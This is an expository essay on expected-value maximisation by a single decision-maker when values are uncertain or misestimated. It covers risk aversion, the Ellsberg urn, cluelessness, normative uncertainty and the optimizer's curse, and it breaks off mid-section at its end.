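# Expected-value maximisation by a single decision-maker when the values are uncertain or wrongly estimated

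## Expected value, its estimates, and three meanings of "safe"

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The decision-maker lists the outcomes each option could have, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. The decision-maker then takes the option with the highest expected value.

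The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should carry it. If carrying the umbrella were instead worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but leaving it at home would have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and she should leave it. The rule therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and a decision-maker who ranks the outcomes correctly but gets their values somewhat wrong can choose the wrong option.

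Philosophers dispute whether a rational person has to follow the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing means to one's ends) and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Even someone who fully accepts the rule can still have a practical problem, because the rule requires the right values and probabilities, and people have only estimates of them.

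### Money and utility

The numbers in the sum can measure a resource, such as money, or utility, which is how good an outcome is for the decision-maker or in the decision-maker's judgement. These two measures can rank the same options differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with a half chance of 20,000 ducats and a half chance of nothing. The ticket's expected payoff is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli argued that a rich man would be wise to buy it for 9,000 ducats but a pauper would not, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

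A decision-maker is risk-neutral about a resource if it values a gamble at the average payoff in that resource, however widely the payoffs spread. Maximising expected money is risk-neutral about money by definition, but maximising expected utility is risk-neutral about money only if utility rises in a straight line with money. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an agent chooses between 40 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of 100 dollars. The gamble averages 50 dollars, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. Suppose instead that the agent has one of the curved utility functions that Forethought considers, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. If it starts with nothing, the certain 40 dollars has a utility of about 0.330 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.316, so the agent maximises expected utility by taking the 40 dollars. If the 0.01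 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the curve would be almost straight over small sums, and the agent would be close to risk-neutral about gambles of around a thousand dollars but still very averse to gambling with fortunes.

Some papers call expected-utility maximisation risk-neutral without qualification. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) does so in its main text, but adds in a note that there are ways to capture risk aversion within the theory. An expected-utility maximiser is always neutral about spread in *utility*, but it can be averse to spread in money, land or lives to any degree. Much of what people fear from a "ruthless" maximiser, such as betting everything on a slightly favourable coin toss, is the behaviour of maximisers whose utility is linear in the resource they are betting.

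### True values, estimates and errors

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, take the true value of an option to be the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would arrive at. What a real decision-maker has is a value estimate. As the passage from their paper reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, puts it, the estimate might come from a 50,000-dollar consulting study where the full calculation would cost millions. Some decision analysts dislike the word "true" here, since an expected value depends on what the decision-maker knows, but the term has stuck. The estimation error is the gap between the two numbers:

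estimate = true value + estimation error

A positive error means the option looks better than it is. More effort shrinks the error but seldom removes it, and this is true for AI systems too. Forethought points out that maximising expected utility exactly is in general computationally intractable, so an AI system can at best approximate it.

The true value is still an average, and the outcome of one decision can be far from it. If the walker leaves her umbrella at home based on a forecast that gave the correct chance of rain, and gets soaked, the cause is bad luck rather than an error in her estimate. Such luck tends to cancel over many decisions, but whether estimation error does depends on its source.

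Random error is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, and it averages zero. An estimate with only random error is unbiased, meaning that if analysts could repeat their study of the same option many times, the results would average out at the true value. Systematic bias shifts estimates in the same direction every time. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives an example with both. Every option is truly worth 0, and the estimates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who knows about the bias of 0.5 can subtract it from every estimate, but the random scatter will remain.

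Estimates can be biased because a project's promoters gain from quoting a low cost, or because people are often overoptimistic even when they have nothing to gain. Adding the same bias to every estimate, say 0.5, makes the estimated values wrong but leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The choice can change if the bias favours one kind of option over another.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö made the one attempt to measure how much of the disappointment in large projects comes from systematic bias. They fitted a statistical model to data on 5,610 transport infrastructure projects from 2000 to 2014, whose cost overruns totalled 2.77 billion dollars, and attributed only about 24% of the overrun to bias. They attributed the rest to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the chosen option's estimate to exceed its true value because selection favours overestimated options. This split depends partly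 on their model, since nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

### One optimiser instead of many

A single optimiser is one decision-maker, human, institutional or artificial, that picks the option with the highest value estimate for everyone affected. A health ministry that funds whichever programme has the largest estimated benefit is close to being one within its own field. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term "singleton" for the far end of the scale, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can be a single optimiser, but it need not maximise anything. For example, a democratic world republic full of quarrelling factions would count as a singleton.

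People propose a central decision-maker mostly to avoid the problems that arise without one. Bostrom's list of these problems includes arms races, which are costly even when they never lead to war, and a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. Problems can arise even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one releases them because it judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the temperature drops for all twenty. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action happens. The paper calls the resulting excess of harmful initiatives the unilateralist's curse.

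The case against centralising is also mostly about power and competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Competing projects have an incentive to hurry and neglect safety, but they also have some incentive to scrutinise each other and to sell safer systems. A merged project would also hold far more power than any one of them. Forethought calls the overall balance "very unclear" and leans tentatively against merging. Bostrom's worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly governed state loses ground to its neighbours, its people emigrate, and it can copy better-run countries, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to exert these pressures or serve as models. The essay *AI Monotheism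 vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that if only one dominant AI will ever govern the world, its builders must get its values right at the first attempt, because a runner-up who could have done better would be no help.

Even if the single optimiser is secure, well-meaning and unopposed, it still acts on estimates. Centralising settles whose estimate counts but does not by itself make that estimate more accurate, and it may make estimating harder. An optimiser that chooses for everyone has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utility only records each individual's preferences, there is no clear, meaningful way to compare Alice's 10 with Bob's 10. The optimiser will have to choose how much weight to give each person's utility, and if it chooses wrongly, more data about Alice and Bob may not reveal the mistake. We therefore still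 need to know how accurate the optimiser's estimates are and what happens when they are wrong.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Whether wrong estimates make a maximiser unsafe depends on what "safe" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

"Safe" can mean *low loss*. Loss is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one, so it is low when the chosen option is truly worth nearly as much as the best.

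"Safe" can mean an *accurate promise*, where the chosen option's true value is close to its estimate. The measure is the shortfall, which is the estimate minus the true value. A treasury that has already budgeted for a project's estimated savings cares a great deal about the shortfall, even if no better project was available.

"Safe" can also mean *low disaster risk*, where the choice has only a small probability of an unrecoverable outcome, such as bankruptcy, extinction or the permanent loss of control.

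A choice can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two projects are truly worth 10 and 3, with estimates of 2 and 3. The optimiser picks the second and is not disappointed, because the project is worth exactly its estimate, but loses 7 units of value by not picking the first. Now suppose two projects are both truly worth 0, with estimates of 1.5 and 0.3. The optimiser picks the first and loses nothing, because the other project is no better, but gets 1.5 less than estimated. Smith and Winkler describe options of equal true value as in a sense the worst possible case. This is true for disappointment, but such options are the best possible case for loss, because no choice among them can be a mistake.

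Disaster risk can be high when the estimates contain no error at all. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets:

| Bet | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half chance of winning 10 | half chance of losing 1 | 4.5 |
| B | half chance of winning 1,000,010 | half chance of losing 1,000,001 | 4.5 |
| C | one chance in a million of winning about 5.5 million | near-certainty of losing 1 | 4.5 |

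If the payoffs are money, a risk-neutral bettor with a million to her name might pick B. Her estimate of 4.5 is exact and no alternative has a higher expected payoff, but she has an even chance of ruin. If she picks C, she also correctly estimates a gain of 4.5, but she will almost certainly end up 1 poorer. An accurate promise in the sense above is accurate on average, and the result of a single bet can be far from that average.

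A defender of expected utility can reply that if ruin is as bad as it sounds, it should have a very low utility, and bet B would then never have come out level with A. This is correct. A maximiser whose utilities and probabilities are right needs no separate requirement to keep disaster risk low, because it takes such a risk only when the prospects justify it. The reply is weaker when the maximiser has to use estimates. It then depends on the estimates of the worst outcome's utility and probability being right, and if that outcome is irreversible, the maximiser has no chance to correct them and choose again.

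Avoiding disaster is not enough by itself either, because a decision-maker that turns down every uncertain project will rarely ruin anyone but may miss out on a lot of value.

### A running example

Suppose a foundation has one grant to give and eleven applicants. One applicant runs a vaccination programme with a long record, and the foundation knows the programme's value almost exactly. The other ten are speculative research ventures that, unknown to the foundation, would achieve nothing.

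| Projects | True value of each | Estimate of each |
|---|---|---|
| One well-understood project | 1 | 1 |
| Ten speculative projects | 0 | 0 plus a normal random error with standard deviation 1 |

The ten errors are independent and unbiased. Each has about a two-in-three chance of falling between −1 and 1, and about a 19-in-20 chance of falling between −2 and 2. The foundation sees eleven estimates, takes each at face value, and funds the option with the highest estimate. It loses nothing if it funds the vaccination programme and 1 if it funds any of the others.

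This example is close to one of Smith and Winkler's, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have the same normal errors. It adds the vaccination programme so that a wrong choice loses value. The foundation's choice is easier than many real decisions in three ways. Its estimates have normal errors, which are seldom very large, while real errors can be more extreme. The errors are also independent, so they do not all point the same way, whereas the estimates for several plans to develop one oil field (a case from Smith and Winkler) all depend on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. Finally, none of the eleven projects can do harm, so the worst result is a wasted grant.

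## What it means for an expected value to be uncertain

Suppose someone can take a bet that pays 100 dollars if a business venture succeeds and nothing if it fails. She does not know the venture's chance of success, but she has a 50% credence (degree of belief) that it is 0.2 and a 50% credence that it is 0.8. The bet's expected value is 20 dollars if the chance is 0.2 and 80 dollars if it is 0.8, so she might well say that its expected value is uncertain. On the standard view in decision theory, this uncertainty should make no difference to her choice.

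### The averaging argument

The bettor can average the two expected values in the same way as she averages payoffs:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50

Her overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If she bets once, she has a half chance of 100 dollars and a half chance of nothing, the same as if she bet on a fair coin landing heads. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging the expected values under each possibility, weighted by their probabilities, gives the overall expected value. If she also doubts whether her two credences should be 50% each, she can average over that doubt too, and she still ends up with one number.

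The equivalence still holds if the bettor is risk-averse. If winning 100 dollars has a utility of u for her and winning nothing has a utility of 0, a bet with success probability p has an expected utility of p × u. This is linear in p, so only the average of p matters. If her caution leads her to value the venture at only 40 dollars, she should value the coin bet at 40 dollars too.

### Repeated bets and learning

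The equivalence holds for a one-off bet. Suppose instead that she can bet twice, at 50 dollars a bet, with the same chance of success both times. With the coin, her average gain is zero whatever she does. With the venture, the first bet also gains zero on average, but she can use its result to decide whether to bet again. After a success, her credence that the chance is 0.8 rises from 50% to 80%, so the probability of a second success is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a second bet gains 18 dollars on average. After a failure, the probability is 0.32, so she stops. The first bet has a 50% chance of success, so her plan gains 9 dollars on average.

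She could also investigate before betting. If she could bet ten times and someone offered to tell her the true chance beforehand, she would bet all ten times if it was 0.8, gaining 300 dollars on average, and not bet at all if it was 0.2. The information is therefore worth up to 150 dollars to her if she is risk-neutral over such sums. Investigating a coin already known to be fair would be worth nothing.

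Repetition also changes the spread of results. Ten bets at a cost fixed in advance average five successes with either the coin or the venture. The standard deviation is about 1.6 successes with the coin but about 3.3 with the venture, because all ten venture bets depend on the same unknown chance of success and so tend to succeed or fail together. A bettor who is averse to risk in her total winnings should prefer the coin.

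A maximiser who evaluates the whole series of bets will get these answers, so none of this is a problem for expected-value maximisation itself. The mistake is to replace the unknown chance with 0.5 at the start and then plan as if nothing more could be learned.

### What the argument assumes

The averaging argument depends on four assumptions: the decision-maker has one probability distribution, it covers all the possibilities that matter, she knows how valuable each outcome is on a single scale, and the number she acts on is her actual expectation, not a rough calculation that leaves out some of what she knows. People call an expected value "uncertain" both when all four assumptions hold and when one of them fails, so the word covers at least four situations.

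| Situation | What the decision-maker has | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged uncertainty | Credences over all relevant possibilities, and known values | Settles a one-off choice |
| Noisy estimate | A calculation that omits some of her other evidence | Settles the choice only after she has turned the estimate into an expectation |
| Ambiguity or a misspecified model | Several plausible distributions, or a model with possibilities missing | Gives no single answer until she settles on probabilities |
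| Uncertain values | Several views about what is worth having | Works only if the views share a scale, and can depend on the order of averaging |

### The Ellsberg urn

The usual defence of assuming a single probability distribution comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people violate the axioms and do not want to obey them.

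His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 dollars | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 dollars | 0 | 100 dollars |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |

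Suppose a ball drawn at random has a one-third chance of being red and a two-thirds chance of being black or yellow, but the chance of black alone could be anything from zero to two thirds. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences. Anyone who bets on red over black because red is more likely must also think "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow", since including yellow raises both chances by the same amount. People seem to prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second because they know the odds of those bets.

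Someone who follows the averaging argument, with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones, puts the chance of black at one third and is indifferent within each pair. Ellsberg tried his examples on leading decision theorists. Some kept to the axioms, while others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their choices even after seeing the conflict.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, replied by imagining that the bettor tosses a coin, and gets the bet on red if it lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Whatever ball comes out, she has a half chance of 100 dollars. The same is true if heads gives her the bet on black and tails the bet on "red or yellow". So she loses nothing by swapping both of her favourite bets for the ones she liked less. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, which is true for a person who faces just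 one of the bets. But Raiffa's point matters to anyone who makes many choices, because unknown odds that look worrying in each bet can cancel out across a collection of bets.

A person who still wants to avoid unknown odds has to reject the averaging step. *Uncertainty Aversion with Second-Order Utilities and Probabilities* points out that standard expected utility attributes all caution to the curve of utility for money, so under that theory no one can be more cautious about black than about red when the prizes are equal. In the paper's model, people can be more averse to a bet when its probabilities are more ambiguous. A simple way to get this effect is to apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each possible expected value before averaging. For the business venture, averaging the square roots of 20 and 80 and then squaring the result gives 45 dollars, while the coin bet stays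 at 50. It is still disputed whether a rational person may choose this way, and by which rule.

### Long-run consequences

Unlike the colours in the urn, the consequences of a real decision can't all be listed, and they continue for as long as there is anyone to affect. The philosopher James Lenman used this as an argument against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his premises that many acts affect which people will come to exist, and that such acts plausibly have massive effects that we cannot know. The consequences we can foresee are then a tiny part of the total.

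In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people get home, which changes which children they conceive, so everything those children do is a consequence of the decision to help. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects should not be expected to cancel. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. The actual long-run consequences will therefore almost certainly outweigh the good done to the old lady, and nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad.

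Greaves argues that the *expected* consequences do cancel. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help does. If the two get equal credence, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. This reasoning depends on some form of the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book has a one-coloured cover could use it to give red a credence of 1/2 (red or not red) or 1/n (one of n possible colours). Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, because medical statistics and everyday reasoning rely on one. The decision whether to help the old lady is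 then a case of averaged uncertainty with an enormous spread, and Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness lacks this symmetry. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and the standard calculation of its cost-effectiveness counts only the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. Saving children also changes the size of the population, probably for generations. There are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the children. Foreign money for health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. These arguments are not symmetric, so indifference gives no reason to assume that the effects sum to zero.

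An orthodox Bayesian, who thinks rational people always have precise credences, can reply that the donor should weigh the arguments as best she can, settle on some credences and maximise. Greaves concedes that this may be right, but explores an alternative, imprecise credence, in which the donor keeps a set of probability distributions because the evidence does not favour any one of them. Suppose the direct benefit of a batch of bednets is 10 and the expected side effects range from −30 to 30 across the set. The expected value of donating then ranges from −20 to 40. Donating has a higher expected value than keeping the money under some of the distributions and a lower one under others, so the donor can no longer decide between them just by maximising expected value.

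It is unclear how far this problem extends. Greaves notes that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes. The orthodox reply always produces a decision, but two careful donors can form different credences from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about bednets, and neither will find out in their lifetime whose credences were more accurate.

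### Uncertain values

A decision-maker can also know all the facts and still be unsure what they are worth. A parent may wonder how much a child's independence matters, or a government how much weight to give to inequality. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, examine how expected value could work in such cases. The usual proposal is to treat each view of what matters as a hypothesis, and to average what the views say about an option a:

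V(a) = Σ Pr(v) × v(a)

Here v(a) is the value of the option according to view v, and Pr(v) is the decision-maker's credence that this view is correct.

The formula needs values that people can compare across views, and Dietrich and Jabarian call this assumption strong and debatable. Suppose a foundation is split evenly between two views. On one, project A is worth 3 and project B is worth 1. On the other, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. A wins with an average of 1.5 against 1. If the numbers in the second view were ten times larger, its ranking of the projects would stay the same, but B would now win by 5.5 to 1.5. The foundation cannot learn which scale to use from more facts about the projects. This is the same problem as comparing Alice's 10 with Bob's 10, except that one decision-maker now holds both scales. Not everyone thinks the scales have to be found. *Normative uncertainty without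 theories* (Carr, 2020) proposes a decision theory that avoids comparisons between rival moral theories altogether.

Even with a common scale, the order of averaging can matter. In an example from Dietrich and Jabarian, the decision-maker is torn evenly between two views, both of which are averse to risk in value itself. Each of them puts a half chance of value 4 and a half chance of value 0 at only 1, when the plain average is 2. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other. A different option has a half chance of an outcome that both views put at 4 and a half chance of one that both put at 0. Both options give her a half chance of 4 and a half chance of 0, but four ways of taking the expected value disagree about them:

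| Version of expected value | Outcome certain, value disputed | Outcome uncertain, value agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: average each view's value for the option | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post: average the values of final outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante: let each view judge the whole uncertain prospect | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse: fix the outcome, then let each view judge the uncertainty about values | 1 | 2 |

The versions differ in which uncertainty they penalise as risk. The standard formula penalises uncertainty about facts but not uncertainty about values, and it is not obvious why a cautious person would want that. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions agree in every case if and only if the decision-maker is certain that an option's value is the expected value of its outcome. Someone with that certainty gets the same result from averaging in any order, by the law of iterated expectations. Dietrich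 and Jabarian suspect that few people, if any, are so certain.

### Noisy estimates and the dispute over shaky ones

The remaining premise, that the number in use is an expectation, fails most often in practice. An unbiased estimate can differ from the value a decision-maker should expect after seeing it. Suppose 300 ventures apply for funding, of which 270 are worth 0 and 30 are worth 10. A study of each venture comes out 10 too low, exactly right or 10 too high, with equal probability, so the studies are unbiased. The ventures with an estimate of 10 will include about 90 worthless ones whose estimates are 10 too high and about 10 that are worth 10, so their average true value is about 1. A funder who knows these proportions should expect 1 from such a venture, and if she acts on 10 she has mistaken a study result for her expectation. Shrinkage corrects this error by moving the estimate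 towards a prior average.

It is less clear whether any reason for caution remains after she has made every adjustment she can. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, an essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two chances to make 100 dollars. One is a fair coin toss. The other pays if a little-understood business goes public, and he lowers his best guess of that probability from 60% to 50% to be conservative. Both chances then have an expected value of 50 dollars. Karnofsky holds that the estimate for the business is less well supported and should count for less in the decision, even if the 50% already includes the proper adjustments.

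A strict Bayesian would call this double counting. If the 50% reflects everything the investor knows, including how little she knows about businesses, then her expectation is 50 dollars and already includes her doubts. If she is still reluctant, either she does not believe the 50% or she dislikes unknown odds, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

Karnofsky's formal proposal is easier to defend than his informal one. He imagines several models of the same decision, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the decision-maker's own track record. Model i gives an expected value eᵢ, and a better-informed version of it would give some other number, which he treats as spread around eᵢ with standard deviation uᵢ. If the spreads are normal and independent and one multiplies the distributions together, the combined expected value is

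Σ(eᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

so a shakier model gets less weight. Take an investor whose past bets have mostly lost money, and suppose that her record suggests a value of −20 dollars with a standard deviation of 20. If her calculation of 50 dollars has a standard deviation of 5, as it might for something close to a coin toss, the combined value is about 46 dollars and she should invest. If it has a standard deviation of 50, the combined value is about −10 and she should not.

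A strict Bayesian can accept all of this, because the investor's expectation is the combined figure, and the 50 dollars was only one piece of evidence for it. The combined figure needs no further discount. The formula also doesn't always give a lower figure when the calculation is less certain. If her track record had also suggested 50 dollars, the combined figure would be 50 however uncertain the calculation was. If it had suggested 80, a less certain calculation would have raised the combined figure.

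Multiplying the distributions makes sense if the models are independent pieces of evidence about one quantity, and the spreads then matter. If the models are rival hypotheses, only one of which can be right, the averaging argument applies. An investor with a 50% credence in each would then expect 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−20) = 15 dollars, regardless of the spreads. Because the multiplication formula assumes independence, it gives too much combined weight to models that share an error.

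The choice of method matters most for extreme claims. Karnofsky considers a claim that a donation will save 10^50 lives. A donor who feels too unsure to assign this a probability below one in a million will calculate an expected 10^44 lives saved and conclude that no other donation could do as much good. Karnofsky objects that she has reasoned from confusion to near-certainty about what to do. In his framework, her estimate is so widely spread that multiplying it with an ordinary view of what charities achieve leaves that view almost unchanged. If she instead treats the two as rival hypotheses and gives the extreme one even a small credence, it dominates the average. Karnofsky wants to be someone who would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse a stranger in the street who merely claimed to offer such a chance.

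He also doubts that people can find their all-things-considered probability by asking themselves what odds they would accept. He thinks the answer usually reflects only one model, and that the overall probability may be harder to work out than whether the action is a good idea. Someone who could buy Apple shares at half the market price would know that she should, without having a reliable probability for any particular future price. This is a good reason to distrust a stated 50%, though a strict Bayesian can agree and say that the investor has not finished calculating her probability.

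Karnofsky's side still has a difficulty, because the detailed example in his essay uses medians instead of means. He explains in an added note that distributions with very fat tails gave unrealistically high means. He maintains that his qualitative points also hold for means, but he did not construct a realistic example to show this. An expected value is a mean, so a decision-maker who switches to the median because the mean is unrealistically high is no longer maximising expected value.

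## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Even with one trusted probability distribution, a known scale of value and unbiased estimates, a decision-maker can find that the options she picks are worth less than she expected. An unbiased estimate is right on average, but the highest of several is usually too high.

Suppose a decision-maker picks whichever of two projects has the higher estimate, and both are truly worth 0. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. In three of the four equally likely pairs of estimates, at least one project has an estimate of 1, so she picks a project with that estimate. In the fourth, both estimates are −1. The estimate of the project she picks therefore averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although each project's own estimate averages 0. Since the project is worth 0, she expects 0.5 more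 than she gets, on average.

### The general argument

The same thing happens with other kinds of error. Whichever option wins, its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, since otherwise the best option would have won. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so it averages the best true value, and the winning estimate must average at least as much. But the chosen option cannot be worth more than the best one. This gives a chain of two inequalities:

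average winning estimate ≥ best true value ≥ average true value of the chosen option

The average shortfall is the difference between the two ends of the chain, and it is above zero unless the best option always has the highest estimate. That would happen if every estimate contained the same error, and the shortfall would then average zero. The argument requires the estimates to be unbiased, but they need not be normally distributed or independent.

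Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split the shortfall at the middle of the chain:

shortfall = (winning estimate − best true value) + loss

This loss is called regret. The equation holds for every choice, so a decision-maker's disappointment always combines an inflated estimate with a possibly inferior option.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker gets on average 0.85 less than she expects. This shortfall is entirely due to overestimation, because the options are equally good. She is disappointed seven times out of eight, since the highest estimate is above zero unless all three are below it. The average shortfall would be 0.56 with two such options, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred, and doubling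 the standard deviation of the errors would double each shortfall. With heavy-tailed errors, the average shortfall can rise much faster as options are added.

Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, but others had already described the effect. Smith and Winkler cite a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects, and J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. The mathematics is similar, although the auction has many bidders with one estimate each and the optimizer's curse needs only one person with several estimates. Many statisticians and economists now use "winner's curse" for both.

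### The 2007 correction

Options seldom have exactly equal true values, and the curse is weaker when one of them is clearly better. Smith and Winkler's original paper also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, again with normal errors of standard deviation 1. A reader, Tim Nieman, noticed that the results were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. Some of the rows are:

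| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average shortfall as published | Corrected average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the options differ by one standard deviation of error, the average shortfall is still nearly two thirds of what it is when they are equal, though the published figures made the curse look as if it almost vanished at gaps of one or two standard deviations.

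Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model but do not say what it was. Recalculating the numbers suggests that they left out the loss from picking an inferior option, because the published figures match the first part of the shortfall, the winning estimate minus the *best* option's true value. At a gap of 1.0, the loss from picking an inferior option averages 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. It is zero when the options are equal and small when they are far apart, because wrong picks are then rare. It is larger in between, where wrong picks are fairly common and each one loses a fair amount of value.

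### Wrong forecasts and wrong choices

Although the decision-maker picks an inferior option 27% of the time at a gap of 1.0, she has no better rule than picking the highest estimate if she has the same prior expectations about every option and every estimate has the same normal error. Under those conditions, the same estimate implies the same expected true value for any option, and a higher estimate implies a higher one. The option with the highest estimate therefore has the highest expected true value. She should lower her forecast of what it will deliver, but lowering all the estimates by the same rule leaves their order unchanged.

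Gelman (2026) makes this point about decision trees in *The optimizer's curse*. In his example, chance determines which of many situations a person will face, and in each one she takes whichever of two options looks better. If she values the whole tree by averaging the winning estimates, her figure will be too high, even though her individual decisions are not bad. Adding more situations does not reduce the bias, because it is in the same direction every time. If both options in every situation are truly equal and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the tree looks 0.56 too valuable whether it has ten situations or ten thousand.

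A/B tests come close to meeting the conditions for trusting the top estimate. A company shows different versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors, usually in equal numbers, and adopts the version with the best average result. Berman and colleagues simulated such tests to compare ways of correcting for the curse. One way, sample splitting, is to pick the winner using half of the data and estimate its value using the other half. The estimate is unbiased because the second half had no influence on the pick.

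Splitting the data makes the forecast less biased but the choice worse. For example, two versions might have true averages that differ by 0.2 standard deviations of an individual visitor's result, with 50 visitors seeing each. By the formula in the paper, a company would then pick the worse version about 16% of the time if it used all the data and about 24% of the time if it used half. It can avoid this by choosing with all the data and correcting only the forecast, for example with a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by repeatedly resampling the data.

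Berman and colleagues also matched a simulation to results from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. The simulation had 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions, each with an 82% chance of having no effect. The bias grew with the number of versions. The best method for accurate forecasts depended on the number of versions and on what the company wanted to forecast, but picking the version with the highest uncorrected average was best for keeping loss low throughout.

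A wrong forecast can still cause a wrong choice when the winner has to beat something outside the test. If the new page costs money to build, or must replace a well-tested old one, the company needs to know *how much* better it is, and an inflated estimate may lead it to switch without any benefit. Berman and colleagues note, however, that correcting estimates tends to make them more variable, so the company may no longer be able to say with confidence that a better page is better.

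### Options that are not equally well understood

The foundation in the running example has this problem. Its estimate for the vaccination programme is exactly 1, so the programme wins only if all ten estimates for the speculative projects are below 1. Each of these is below 1 with probability 0.841, and their errors are independent, so the probability that all ten are below 1 is

0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

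In the other 82% of cases, a worthless project has the highest estimate and the foundation funds it. The foundation therefore gets 0.18 on average, when always funding the good project would have given it 1. The winning estimate averages about 1.59, so the average shortfall is 1.41. Of this, 0.59 is the amount by which the average winning estimate exceeds the good project's value, and 0.82 is the average value lost by funding worthless projects instead of the good one. Choosing among the eleven applicants at random would have given 0.09 on average, so the foundation's analysis has gained it very little.

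More applicants make things worse:

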